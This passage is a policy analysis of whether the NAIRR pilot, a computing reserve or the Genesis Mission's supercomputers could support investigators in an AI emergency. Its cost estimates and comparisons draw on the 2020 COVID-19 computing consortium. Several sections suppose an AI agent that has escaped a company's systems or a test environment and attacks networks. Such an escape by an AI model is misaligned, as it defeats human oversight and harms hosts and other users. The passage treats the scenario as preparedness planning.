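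The universities didn't own the biggest machines, though. When the consortium began, the Energy Department operated four of the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, and seven of its national laboratories eventually joined. By September 2025, the department's only entry on Michael and Middelkoop's list of NAIRR machines was Argonne's collection of experimental AI hardware. Since 2020, several university centers have added GPUs better suited to running AI models than many of the consortium's machines were. But using the largest federal supercomputers in an emergency would require a new agreement with the Energy Department, as it did in 2020.

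### The same request software, at a much slower pace

NAIRR's request system runs on the same software, XRAS. ACCESS's *XRAS* page lists the NAIRR pilot as a client, and the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *PSC NAIRR FAQ* sends applicants to an XRAS form. Hart and colleagues wrote that the team set up a separate version for the pilot in about a week. In both programs, requests go through scientific review and then to a matching committee of resource providers.

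| | COVID-19 consortium | NAIRR pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Length of proposal | Three pages | Up to three pages |
| Purpose the project must serve | The COVID-19 response | The pilot's research focus areas |
| Pace of review | First project began two days after the first proposal | Monthly batches |
| Opening an account | Usually a day or two | One to three weeks |
| Time limit | Effect expected within six months | Work finished within 12 months |

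The criteria are almost identical too, apart from the purpose a project must serve. To match the consortium's pace, the pilot's managers would have to call reviewers together immediately, and the computing centers would have to put emergency accounts ahead of all others, as staff at several of these centers did in 2020.

This is probably the best part of the case for redirecting NAIRR, but it depends on the changeover now under way, because the operations center may not choose XRAS. If it doesn't, the XRAS team still offers the software as a paid service to other organizations and could presumably set up a separate emergency site.

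As Brase and colleagues noted, the consortium also supported only open, publishable work. The same rule at NAIRR would exclude much of the work on a dangerous model.

### Partners that may have a stake in the answer

Like the consortium, NAIRR is also a public-private partnership, and IBM and Microsoft took part in both. Nvidia, Amazon and Google also belonged to the consortium, but if their cloud offers to NAIRR were still on pause, someone would have to ask them again.

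NAIRR has the advantage that its partners have worked together since 2024, whereas Taylor had to assemble the consortium in less than a week. NAIRR has also added Deep Partnerships, in which some companies collaborate closely with selected research teams instead of only giving them credits. In an emergency, a company engineer who already knows an academic team would be easier to call on than a stranger at a help desk.

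But the partners' interests would be less likely to align in an AI emergency. Taylor remembered that in March 2020 "everyone wanted to help," and no member of the consortium had caused the pandemic. OpenAI and Anthropic are both NAIRR partners, and either could have built the system that caused the emergency. That company might want to help but would also have to consider its legal risk, customers and reputation. Its competitors might be eager to help out of self-interest, so a promise not to influence one another would be hard to rely on. NAIRR already allows a proposal to be hidden from the private partners, which would remove part of the problem, but the project would then have to do without those companies' computing.

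The agreement to take part without liability might not hold either. A failed simulation of a virus wastes some computer time, but an agent that has already broken out of one test environment could conceivably damage the host's network or other users' work. A university's lawyers would probably want more than a statement of intent before letting investigators run such an agent, and the host would need people who knew how to contain it. Contracts could deal with some of these concerns, but the consortium was fast partly because it had so few contracts.

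### Where the founders are now

Gil, Kratsios and Dabbar now have jobs that would matter in an AI emergency. Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (Donovan, *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, 2026). Gil has Dabbar's old post as the Energy Department's under secretary for science. His office oversees 13 of the department's 17 national laboratories (Department of Energy, *Office of the Under Secretary for Science*). He also directs the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American research with AI (Nextgov, *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade*, 2026).

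In 2025 the Senate voted 56 to 40 to confirm Dabbar as deputy secretary of the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. The department's *Paul Dabbar Confirmed as Commerce Deputy Secretary* describes the job as overseeing the department's day-to-day management.

These officials are very well placed to repeat what happened in March 2020. They have worked together on an emergency of this kind, and together they could bring in the White House, many of the national laboratories and the government's AI testers. But none of them runs NSF, and none appears to have proposed using NAIRR in this way. Their experience would also leave with them when they changed jobs, unless someone wrote it into NAIRR's procedures first.

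### What would hold up the analysis once the computers were ready

Two of the organizers' three explanations for their mixed results apply to AI emergencies with little change. Investigators of an escaped agent would need logs and model weights as badly as medical researchers needed patient records, and companies could be at least as slow as hospitals to release them. The investigators would also need a working relationship with CAISI or CISA. The consortium mostly waited for scientists to propose projects, which is a sensible way to find good research but too slow for officials with an urgent question. NAIRR's managers would need to take the question from the agency and find a team to answer it, which neither NAIRR's request process nor the consortium's was designed to do.

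Inexperience with the machines should be less of a problem in an AI emergency than it was in 2020. Many medical groups then had little practice with supercomputers, and basic scientists and drug researchers, who were already used to them, responded fastest. Researchers who test AI models use GPUs all the time, and hundreds of teams have already worked on NAIRR's. Teams with active allocations could start on the first day with whatever computing time they had left, if their hosts agreed to a change of purpose.

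This arrangement would work best for a dangerous open-weight model, because teams could download it and begin testing while officials worked out who should receive the results. If an agent had escaped from a company's systems, NAIRR could have a supercomputer ready in two days, but investigators might still be waiting for the logs.

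## The case for a reserve prepared in advance

The organizers of the COVID-19 consortium were among the first to argue that the country shouldn't have to improvise like that again. A year after its launch, they called for a permanent successor in Scientific American's *The U.S. Needs a National Strategic Computing Reserve*. They compared the idea to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency store of oil, but admitted that their plans were "still embryonic."

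The Office of Science and Technology Policy (2020) had already asked the public for comments on such a reserve. In October 2021 the National Science and Technology Council published a blueprint for one. Eight officials wrote it, four from NSF and the rest from the Energy Department, the Defense Department, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the federal program for coordinating computing research (NITRD). If the government had built the reserve they described, officials in an AI emergency would now have an office to call and a list of computer owners who had already agreed to help.

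### What improvising cost in 2020

The blueprint describes the consortium as a success, but staff at the computing centers took on much heavier workloads, and researchers in other fields had to wait while pandemic projects used the machines. The blueprint warns that this kind of diversion could harm the country's long-term competitiveness in science.

They also concluded that responding to an emergency takes permanent staff to handle requests as well as powerful computers. Manish Parashar, a co-author, asked in a presentation to federal computing officials how to "systematize and move beyond ad hoc approaches" (Parashar (2022), in *National Strategic Computing Reserve (NSCR)*).

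The argument is probably stronger for AI emergencies, which may leave no time to work out the rules along the way.

### Civilian ships and planes on call

The blueprint's main comparison is with the Civil Reserve Air Fleet and the United States Merchant Marine. These are civilian planes, ships and crews that do ordinary commercial work but can help the military in a crisis. Similarly, the owners of supercomputers would keep using them for research until the government activated the reserve. Volunteer experts would work alongside the owners, and both groups would be "organized, trained, and ready" before an emergency.

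The comparison explains why a reserve needn't sit unused, but it is less helpful on the switch to emergency use. A cargo ship can carry almost anything, but a supercomputer is of little use until someone has installed the right software, obtained the data and opened the accounts. The blueprint addresses this by including software, data and technical staff in the reserve. It also calls for secure ways to share private datasets with researchers during a crisis. In an AI emergency, the equivalent would be a company's logs and model weights.

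### How the reserve would work

A program office would run the reserve. Between crises it would recruit computer owners, negotiate agreements with them and hold at least one exercise a year. The exercises would test the software and let the computing staff get to know the people who would use the machines in an emergency, such as hurricane modelers and crisis managers.

The office would also write the criteria for activating the reserve and for shutting it down. When an event met the criteria for activation, the office would start the approval process. A separate federal body would approve the activation, coordinate the agencies and make sure that the reserve followed the law and protected private data. An advisory board would review the whole arrangement from time to time.

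If an emergency didn't fit any of the triggers, the office could consult experts and ask the oversight body to activate the reserve anyway. This would matter for AI because the blueprint's examples include wildfires, chemical spills and endangered space missions, but no emergency caused by an AI system.

Once the reserve was active, the office would receive proposals and match them with machines, much as the consortium did. It would also track usage and results, and return the machines to normal work afterward.

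The agreements with computer owners would cover urgent access and how the government would pay for it. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which builds supercomputers, went further in one of the seven responses to the request for comments, arguing that owners shouldn't be able to opt out once their machines matched a need. Under the consortium's light agreements, members helped voluntarily. A binding promise would stop a company from withdrawing its computers when investigators began examining its own AI model, but companies that now give NAIRR free credits might refuse to sign.

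NAIRR has counterparts for some parts of this design, although NSF set them up for ordinary research.

| Part of the proposed reserve | Nearest equivalent at NAIRR |
|---|---|
| Program office that prepares for emergencies | A management office and an operations center for research and teaching |
| Written triggers for starting and stopping | None published |
| Agreements signed in advance for urgent use | Partners' offers of computing for research and teaching |
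| At least one exercise a year | None announced |
| Separate federal body that approves activation | A steering committee with no published emergency role |
| Extra computing capacity for emergencies | None announced |

### What it would cost

The blueprint estimates that the program office would cost $2 million a year and a shared software platform another $2 million. The platform would link the members' machines, assign time on them and run users' programs across them. Each agency would also buy 20% more computing than it otherwise needs. The blueprint bases this percentage on agencies' experience with similar arrangements, which it doesn't name.

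An agency that spends $100 million a year on computing would pay $20 million for the extra capacity and $4 million for the office and platform, or $24 million in total. The same office and platform would serve the whole reserve, so five agencies of this size would pay $104 million together, or $20.8 million each.

The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual budget report, puts federal spending on large computing systems and their applications at about $1.89 billion in fiscal year 2025. Twenty percent of that, about $380 million a year, is a rough estimate for the whole government. It is probably too high, because the category includes application software as well as machines, but it shows that most of the money would go to computing. The office and platform would cost much less, together a little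 over half as much per year as the NAIRR Operations Center.

Owners would have to promise "a much larger fraction" of their machines and staff for an emergency than the extra 20%. Suppose a center has 120 units of computing, 20 of them added for the reserve. If it lent 20 units, its ordinary users would still have the 100 they would have had without the reserve. If it lent half of the machine, they would have only 60. The extra capacity would therefore reduce the harm to other research, but a big emergency would still cause some.

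### Work that can't be published

The blueprint describes the consortium's model of supporting only fundamental research as "inadequate for many of the most important NSCR use cases," where NSCR refers to the reserve. Those uses include cybersecurity, the protection of critical infrastructure, disaster recovery, homeland security and defense. The blueprint calls for a reserve that can take on such sensitive work, as well as companies' private research on treatments.

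Escaped agents and discoveries that weaken encryption are both cybersecurity problems, and NAIRR has the same publication rule as the consortium. If the blueprint is right, NAIRR would be unable to help with much of the most important work even with faster reviews.

Their own design doesn't entirely solve the problem, because it still has users submit a plan for releasing their data and code publicly. A team testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon couldn't promise that. Hewlett Packard Enterprise suggested allowing a delay before publication. A delay would suit a software flaw that a company can fix within a few months, but some results might never be safe to release.

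### The 2024 exercise

The reserve took two years to get even a pilot office. In November 2023, Ann Schwartz became the office's first program manager (Hunter, 2023, *CCC's Ann Schwartz Embarks on New Journey at The White House*). She came from the Computing Community Consortium, the academic group that had criticized the 2020 effort as ad hoc. Her job was to plan the permanent office's structure, policies and procedures, and to carry out that plan.

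On August 21, 2024, 20 experts met in Washington for a tabletop exercise on how the reserve might work. NITRD's coordination office and the pilot office sponsored it, and the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research center, ran it. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes the event. A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion of an imagined crisis, so nobody opened an emergency account or moved any work between machines. The results indicate what officials expected to go wrong, but not how fast a reserve could act.

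The participants came from 14 organizations, mostly federal agencies and national laboratories. The University of Utah and the University of California, San Diego, also took part. No companies did, because the organizers had decided to start with the government and bring in industry later. CISA and NIST did not take part either, although CISA had answered the 2020 request for comments. Before the event, the organizers sent a questionnaire about each agency's computers, role in the COVID-19 consortium and legal powers, and received six responses.

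The group discussed two scenarios, neither of which involved AI. The morning scenario was a huge leak of liquefied natural gas at Cove Point, on the Chesapeake Bay. The afternoon scenario was an eruption of Mount Rainier in Washington State, first one week after the event and then six months after. The sponsor had wanted one natural disaster and one caused by people, both large enough to need a coordinated response and a lot of computing.

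For each scenario, participants put notes on four charts covering what their agencies could offer, who would use it, how to choose between requests, and what legal authority they had or needed. They then discussed what they would need from one another and what they could do right away. On the resources chart for the gas leak, someone wrote "Academic compute resources via access to the NAIRR." This seems to be the only direct link between the reserve and NAIRR in any published document. It is a single anonymous note, and Cohen and Patel didn't turn it into a recommendation, but it shows that at least one participant already thought of NAIRR as something to use in a crisis.

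Cohen and Patel reported three findings:

- The reserve could do many different things, and nobody had yet decided which of them it should do.
- Between crises, it could usefully collect information, help agencies coordinate and explain to officials what advanced computing can do.
- Agencies' lack of proper authority would be a major obstacle, and the government should fix this before a crisis.

One uncertainty about the reserve's purpose was whether it should support research, such as predicting how a volcanic eruption will affect the global atmosphere, or operations, such as planning evacuation routes. The planned focus was research, but participants saw that some crises would call for both. Most analysis in an AI emergency would be closer to operational work, because officials would be waiting for the answer before they acted.

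Cohen and Patel recommended regular exercises with more detailed scenarios, and they wanted the organizers to bring in companies, academics and emergency managers. An exercise about an escaped agent would fit both recommendations well, since it would be hard to run without an AI company taking part.

### Why authority was harder than technology

The participants expected technical problems between agencies to be complicated but solvable. If two computer systems don't work together, enough engineers can usually fix them fairly quickly. But Cohen and Patel found that getting the legal authority to join the reserve, or to share resources with another agency, could take months and might require action by Congress or the president, even during a crisis.

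According to the notes, NASA would need emergency authority to let people who weren't already in its systems use its computers, and the National Institutes of Health would need it to open restricted data to outsiders. Only Defense Department users with security clearances could run programs on that department's supercomputers. Agreements to lend out experts took a long time to arrange. One participant asked who would decide when to trigger the reserve, but the exercise didn't produce an answer.

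Conflicting rules on data sharing were another difficulty. Agencies that must make their data public said they would struggle to work with agencies or companies that must keep theirs private, and vice versa. An AI company's logs could easily cause this problem, because they might contain customers' information and trade secrets.

Participants also disagreed about whether agencies should sign agreements with one another or directly with the reserve, and they didn't settle which would be easier. The 14 organizations at the exercise would need 91 agreements to have one between every pair, but only 14 if each signed with the reserve.

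One note was more encouraging for NAIRR. According to the note, NSF needs no authority to lend computers because it owns none. This is probably too simple, because universities run many of NAIRR's machines with NSF money and must follow the terms of their awards. Still, a university center may be freer to lend its machine than a federal agency is.

### What became of the reserve after 2024

The idea came back in March 2025, when NITRD, NSF and the Energy Department hosted a two-day meeting on using computers to support decisions in emergencies. In its June report, the DECIDE Workshop (2025) found "a clear need to create and establish the NSCR." The finding strongly supported the reserve, but it also showed that the reserve still didn't exist more than three years after the blueprint.

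The workshop's recommendations were more ambitious than the blueprint's in some ways. Participants wanted about two exercises a year, rather than the blueprint's minimum of one, and permanent teams with multi-year funding to prepare and run them. They also proposed a coordinating organization, such as a consortium or a center of excellence, to get the reserve started. The exercises would show whether the right models and tools were in the right places and how quickly a response was possible. The report gave the range as "10 minutes versus 3 months", and most AI emergencies would fall in between.

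Companies took part this time, including Google, IBM, Microsoft and GE Aerospace. So did people closely connected to NAIRR, including Dan Stanzione of the Texas Advanced Computing Center and several officials from the NSF office that manages it. Yet the workshop's report never mentions NAIRR. It lists cyberattacks among the threats to the country but treats AI mainly as a tool for responding to disasters.

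The DECIDE Workshop organizers' briefing paper had a similar emphasis. Its main examples were natural disasters, supply chains, pandemics and the power grid. The organizers recognized that getting data was important but left data-sharing agreements out of the workshop's scope. This omission was unfortunate, because participants in the 2024 exercise had identified access to data as a problem in the pandemic and expected it to recur in later crises.

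There are few signs of activity since then. NITRD's staff page for Ann Schwartz describes her as the pilot office's program manager, but her Federation of American Scientists profile lists that work as a previous job and says she is now with the State of Maryland. NITRD's page for the pilot office names no manager, and the latest activity on it is the March 2025 workshop. The May 2026 budget supplement doesn't mention the reserve in its descriptions of 12 areas of federal computing research. The project looks dormant, though the government doesn't seem to have announced that it has closed the pilot office.

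The closest thing to a revival in 2026 came from OpenAI. On May 26 its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote to the leaders of Congress to ask for "strategic compute", a ready supply of chips, data centers, energy and technical staff with which the government could run the most advanced AI models. Like the consortium's leaders five years earlier, he compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. He argued that new models arrive every few months, while new computing capacity takes much longer to build.

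Lehane wanted the government to be able to use models like OpenAI's for defense and cybersecurity, and OpenAI would benefit if it did. He didn't mention the 2021 blueprint or NAIRR, and he wasn't asking for a way to investigate those models after an accident. But if a developer handed over its model weights, investigators would need secure GPUs under the government's control, and this is roughly what he was asking Congress to provide.

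### Objections and replies

The most basic objection, which the exercise's participants raised themselves, is that nobody has said what the reserve is for. They pointed out that the Federal Emergency Management Agency had more than a dozen emergencies in effect at the time, and the reserve couldn't respond to all of them. But if it waited for another crisis on the scale of COVID-19, it might hardly ever be used. Supporters can reply that the program office was supposed to settle this by writing the triggers. A reserve only for AI emergencies would also have a much narrower job. Its trigger could be as simple as a written request from CISA or CAISI for testing that the agency couldn't do itself. Nobody appears to have drafted such a rule, but it would be easier to write than one that also covered other emergencies, such as volcanic eruptions.

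Cost is a harder problem. The blueprint would have the extra machines do ordinary research between emergencies so they wouldn't be idle, which is a good answer to the charge of waste, but someone would still have to pay for them. In its request for fiscal year 2026, the White House proposed cutting NSF's spending on large computing systems and their applications from about $207 million to $40 million. Adding 20% to the $207 million would have cost about $41 million, a quarter of the proposed cut. Congress doesn't have to follow the president's request, but an administration that proposes a cut of this size seems unlikely to pay for spare capacity.

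A cheaper version would leave out the extra machines and keep the office, the agreements and the exercises. It would cost only a few million dollars a year, and less if the NAIRR Operations Center took on some of the work. But every hour of computing for an emergency would again be taken from other research.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise also warned that a crisis could disable the reserve's own computers. This is a real possibility when the emergency is an AI agent that attacks computer systems. The DECIDE Workshop recommended building in redundancy. NAIRR already has some, because its machines are in different places and belong to many owners. However, an attack through a shared login system or shared software could still affect several machines at once.

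The reserve also has no statute of its own, so a new administration can let the project lapse without repealing anything. The blueprint cites federal statutes for the air fleet and the Merchant Marine, but nothing similar seems to exist for computing. Supporters can reply that the COVID-19 consortium didn't need a statute, and that agencies can already sign many kinds of agreement with each other. This reply is more convincing for university centers, which could probably promise NSF emergency time on their machines without waiting for Congress, than for NASA and the National Institutes of Health, which would still need the emergency powers that participants asked for in 2024.

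## The case for keeping the resource for research and using other federal computers

Redirecting NAIRR in an emergency would take computers away from researchers, and a reserve would do the same in a large crisis. The government could instead leave NAIRR to its users and do the urgent analysis on other federal machines, mainly the Energy Department's. Nobody seems to have publicly argued for this as a policy on AI emergencies, probably because there has been no proposal to oppose. The arguments for it come mostly from people discussing other subjects.

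### Who would lose their computers

NAIRR exists because many researchers can't get the computing they need for AI work. The task force that designed it made this argument in 2023, and witnesses repeated it to the House science committee on February 6, 2024, two weeks after the pilot began. McKenzie (2024), in *AI Research Advocates Seek to Democratize US Supercomputing Infrastructure*, reported that Georgia Tech was spending about $200 million a year on AI-related research and still struggled to meet demand for computing. Chaouki Abdallah, the university's head of research, told the committee that one researcher had switched to a more advanced version of ChatGPT and used up an institute's $1,000 monthly budget for it in a day. This is better evidence of small budgets than of a shortage of supercomputers. Louay Chamra, an engineering dean at Oakland University in Michigan, said that universities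 with less research had an even harder time.

Money is one barrier to access. Another is that the resources are hard to navigate, as Antypas (2024), then head of NSF's research computing office, told a meeting of supercomputer users in *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through the National AI Research Resource*.

Some NAIRR users have few alternatives. Bates described how Southern Oregon University, which has few computers of its own, teaches undergraduates the basics of machine learning on Jetstream2, a system at Indiana University. If Jetstream2 were diverted to an emergency in the middle of a term, the class might have no other system to use. Tess deBlanc-Knowles of NSF told the House committee that the pilot's success would depend on how many underserved researchers it reached and how varied their projects were. By that standard, giving the machines to a few experienced laboratories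 would be a setback, even if the emergency work was worthwhile.

Using the resource in an emergency could also be unfair. If a company's model caused the emergency, students and academics would give up their computing to help respond to it.

It is hard to tell how many researchers NAIRR already turns away. Bates wrote of "tremendous demand" in the pilot's first year, when it had made a little over 150 awards, and the program has since grown to several times that size. But NSF's main description of the program covers only the people it has supported, including 6,000 students, not the requests it has refused. The queue could be getting longer even as awards increase, or there could now be room for almost everyone. The argument for protecting NAIRR because of unmet demand would be much stronger with a count of requests against awards.

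### What the 2020 diversion did to other research

The National Science and Technology Council's blueprint for a computing reserve is the main evidence that emergency work displaces other science. The blueprint found that the shift to pandemic research delayed other projects, but it didn't estimate how many or for how long. Such an estimate would be difficult now because the COVID-19 consortium's usage records are incomplete. The blueprint cites the delays as a reason to buy extra computing, not to keep research machines out of the next emergency.

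Of the seven organizations and individuals who commented on the idea of a reserve, only Hewlett Packard Enterprise raised the effect on computer owners' regular missions as a barrier. It suggested that the reserve take on emergencies that fit an owner's mission where possible, and concentrate on computing that responders couldn't get elsewhere. The second suggestion would be a sensible rule for NAIRR, because its users would keep their computers if the Energy Department could supply the machines for an AI emergency.

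The disruption would probably be smaller than in 2020, though. The consortium was still running 19 months after its launch, when the blueprint appeared, whereas an AI emergency might need computers for only a few weeks. A center that gave up half of a machine for two weeks would lose about 2% of that machine's capacity for the year.

That 2% would fall unevenly on users. Most would hardly notice, but those with a deadline or a class that week could lose a lot. David Baker, a Nobel laureate at the University of Washington, received 5,000 hours on the Lonestar system in Texas to model interactions between biological molecules. A search for a rare fault that needed 30,000 one-hour runs would use at least 30,000 of those hours, as much as six projects like Baker's.

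### Ordinary research as preparation

Supporters of NAIRR could argue that its ordinary research and teaching already prepare the country for AI emergencies. Doctoral students at the University of Utah have used the DeltaAI system to test whether language models remain accurate, reliable and robust after being compressed to make them smaller and need less computing power. People who download open-weight models often use compressed copies, so officials dealing with a dangerous open-weight model would want to know how compression changes its behavior. The University of Southern Mississippi uses NAIRR to teach undergraduates how machine learning applies to real cybersecurity problems, and some of those students may later work on incidents.

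The pandemic lends some support to keeping NAIRR for research, because the scientists who responded fastest had gained their experience with supercomputers in ordinary times. NSF says NAIRR has enabled work that might otherwise have been difficult or impossible. If so, constantly interrupting that work would leave fewer trained people for the next crisis.

But this kind of research produces general knowledge, and officials in an emergency would have questions about one particular model. Investigators might learn from the Utah results what to look for in a compressed copy, but somebody would still have to test that copy within days. The students who know most about the subject might have no suitable computer except the one NAIRR lent them for a different project. The value of steady research is therefore a good reason to protect NAIRR's time and money from year to year, but a weak one for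 refusing two weeks' help unless investigators can get a computer somewhere else.

### The Genesis Mission's computers

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on November 24, 2025, is the most obvious place to look for other federal computers. NSF's *Unleashing a new age of AI-enabled scientific discovery through the Genesis Mission*, a letter inviting research proposals, describes the mission's two parts. The American Science and Security Platform will connect supercomputers, laboratories, AI systems and datasets, and researchers will use it to work on a set of national challenges.

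Genesis has grown quickly. In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments and said that more than 15 agencies would contribute, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). By October the program had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

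Its first new supercomputer, Lux, was running at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee by November 20, 2026 (Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). Lux entered the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers in 14th place that month. It is the first of two machines that the chipmaker AMD is developing with the department in a $1 billion deal (Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). The TOP500 ranks machines by a standard mathematical test, which is only a rough guide to how well they run AI models.

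Power Magazine reported that Nvidia and Oracle were building a system of about 10,000 GPUs at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, and that AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise were building one of similar size, presumably Lux, at Oak Ridge. Both were due to start in 2026, although it isn't clear that the Argonne system has started. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs is planned for Argonne in 2027.

These sizes would matter in an emergency. If investigators had to keep 180 test runs going at once for a week, and each run needed eight GPUs, they would use 1,440 GPUs. That is about 14% of a 10,000-GPU system but less than 2% of the 100,000-GPU cluster, where other users might not notice the work.

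### Who can use them, and for what

The platform is for the Energy Department and its Genesis partners, a broad group. Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects selected in July, and national laboratories lead 87, according to *U.S. OSTP and Genesis Mission Updates* (2026), a briefing from UIDP, an association of universities and companies. Mark Skinner, writing for the science policy group SSTI, counted 342 participating institutions, including 142 universities, 157 companies and 16 national laboratories.

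The agencies most likely to need help already take part in Genesis. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, and NIST, which houses CAISI, both belong to a Genesis challenge on detecting biological threats and tracing their source, so an urgent request from either would come from a familiar partner. However, none of the 18 challenges that the White House described in July is about harm caused by an AI system, and Genesis has no published procedure for such an emergency, so the Department of Energy would also have to improvise.

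The Energy Department starts from a better position than NAIRR for secret work. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for nuclear weapons, will use AI under Genesis to speed up the design, testing and certification of weapon components. That work requires secure computers and staff with security clearances. NNSA (2026) has also announced plans for two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The department is even one of the two agencies leading NAIRR Secure.

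Still, Genesis as a whole is not a closed system. It includes many companies and universities, and it now has a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Investigators holding a company's model weights would therefore need the department's restricted machines, which may not be its newest or largest.

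Moving the work to Genesis wouldn't remove AI companies' influence either. Eleven companies have promised its consortium $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia pledged $30 million to the NAIRR pilot, and OpenAI pledged at most $1.25 million. An official investigating an OpenAI model on Genesis computers would be working in a program to which OpenAI had promised at least 160 times as much as it promised NAIRR. The Energy Department's own machines would offer more independence than company credits, but its leaders would still have to consider their relationship with a large partner.

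### How NAIRR and Genesis are connected

In July 2026, NSF announced that it was joining Genesis. In *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone*, Stone offered the agency's experience in AI research, computing and training. Researchers who win grants under NSF's Genesis letter may apply for resources from both NAIRR and the Genesis platform, but the letter doesn't promise them time on any particular machine.

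This arrangement helps individual researchers, but it doesn't commit either agency to lend the other a computer. NSF and the Energy Department are also investing together in autonomous laboratories, where robots and AI run experiments. The agencies don't appear to have published a formal agreement on sharing computers, in an emergency or otherwise. Ellen Zegura, the acting head of NSF's computer science directorate, said their relationship was still evolving (CPS-VO's *NSF’s AI Agenda Focuses on Collaboration and Reducing Adoption Barriers*).

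The two programs may be growing closer than NSF leaders' preferred word, "complementary", suggests. Bruch reported that Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the NAIRR Operations Center, described the center as specifically aligned with Genesis. Holten Stringer, a Washington consultant, went further in contributing to UIDP's briefing, according to which NAIRR "increasingly appears to be used exclusively as a support resource for the Genesis Mission."

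"Exclusively" is probably too strong, since NAIRR still supports college courses and plenty of research unrelated to the national challenges. But if the trend continues, it would weaken the case for reserving NAIRR for research. The resource would increasingly serve subjects the White House had chosen, and the small universities that the witnesses spoke for in 2024 might already have lost access for reasons other than an emergency.

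### The Energy Department's machines are busy too

Using Genesis's computers in an emergency would spare NAIRR's users but take computing time from other researchers. The White House has already promised the department's supercomputers to many projects, including work on childhood cancer, veterans' health and nuclear materials. Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, said in June that the department had received more than 5,000 proposals, a record. In July, 278 were selected, or about one in 18. That much demand shows that the machines won't be idle, but the ratio doesn't measure how full they are, because applicants wanted research money as well as computing.

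Genesis has itself faced complaints about taking resources from other science. In an interview a year after the launch, Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to the program (Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Interrupting Genesis projects for an emergency would lead to similar complaints, this time from the researchers working on those projects.

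The department's past help to NAIRR is mixed evidence of how much it would help in an AI emergency. Oak Ridge had planned to retire its Summit supercomputer at the end of 2023 but kept it running for several more months so that the pilot could use it. Gina Tourassi, who led computing at the laboratory, told the House committee that the department had done this without additional funding and could "lean in once again" if there was enough interest. But the department no longer needed Summit, whereas in an emergency it would have to lend a machine that its own scientists were using.

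### People the laboratories don't employ

The national laboratories have many experts in supercomputing and weapons, but some of the people who know how AI models fail work at universities, including the NAIRR teams at Lafayette and Northeastern. Genesis also includes many universities, but mainly for projects that apply AI to scientific problems. Even with an excellent computer, an investigation limited to the laboratories could miss someone who had seen the same fault before.

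The government could get around this by giving university researchers access to the Energy Department's machines. During the pandemic, academics used the department's supercomputers without joining its staff. NAIRR's managers know which of their users have studied a given type of model, and could pass those names to investigators without interrupting anyone else's work. NSF and the Energy Department would need to settle in advance how outsiders get accounts and who pays them, and researchers without security clearances could work only on the unclassified parts of the investigation.

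## Whether the computing is large enough and could be freed in time

Investigators would have less reason to borrow the Energy Department's machines if NAIRR's own were big enough. NAIRR's machines were probably too small for the largest tests until November 17, 2026, when the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) opened its Horizon supercomputer to its first users. Horizon ranked 24th on that month's TOP500 list and has 4,000 GPUs, as Yarbrough reported in *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (2026). That is about three times as many recent GPUs as NAIRR's other university machines have in total. But researchers keep these machines almost full, so somebody would have to make room for an emergency.

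### What the university centers have

In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed five NAIRR systems with a total of 1,360 GPUs from Nvidia's H100 generation, which can run large modern models. Vista at TACC has 608, DeltaAI at Illinois has 456, Expanse at San Diego has 136, and Bridges-2 at Pittsburgh and Anvil at Purdue have 80 each. TACC's director said in a talk, *Horizon*, that the center has since added a rack of 72 newer GPUs to Vista (Stanzione, 2026). The universities also have about 1,700 older GPUs that would be good enough for small models. Frontera had another 360, but TACC planned to close it at the end of September, according to its notice to users, *The Future of Frontera and Horizon*.

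These are the sizes of whole machines, and NAIRR gets only part of their time. For instance, researchers in the University of Texas system have their own route to Vista, while TACC's *Allocations* directs everyone else to NAIRR. TACC's *LCCF Allocations*, which sets out the rules for Horizon, refers to researchers with "Horizon allocations through the NAIRR program", so NAIRR users either have access already or will get it. TACC doesn't seem to have published how much of Horizon NAIRR users can use.

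Horizon is also very new. In August, Stanzione told other supercomputer specialists that the wrong network settings could make a tenfold difference in performance. Investigators who logged in without help from TACC's staff might get only a fraction of the speed they expected.

Some university machines outside NAIRR could help too. Georgia Tech opened Nexus, an AI supercomputer built with NSF support, to researchers across the country in October (Georgia Tech, 2026), but it isn't clear whether NAIRR will offer it. Utah expected its 264-GPU system to be fully running by fall 2026 (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026, *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot*).

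### How much is left of the private pledges

Companies' gifts to NAIRR are hard to compare because they are described in different units. The simplest is from Voltage Park, a cloud company that pledged one million hours on H100 GPUs (*5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*). This would keep about 1,390 GPUs running for 30 days, slightly more than the five university systems have between them. Over a year it would keep only 114 running. The largest research allocation in Horizon's early period is also one million GPU hours, given as 500,000 units that are each worth an hour on two GPUs.

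How much computing a dollar of credit buys depends on the price. Stanzione put the cost of renting 1,024 of the newest GPUs from Amazon at $10,000 an hour, or almost $10 per GPU per hour. The table applies that price to the credits that NSF lists, though Nvidia and Microsoft may charge more or less.

| Pledge | What it could run for 30 days | Last known status |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia: $24 million of cloud computing | About 3,400 GPUs | On pause in January 2026 |
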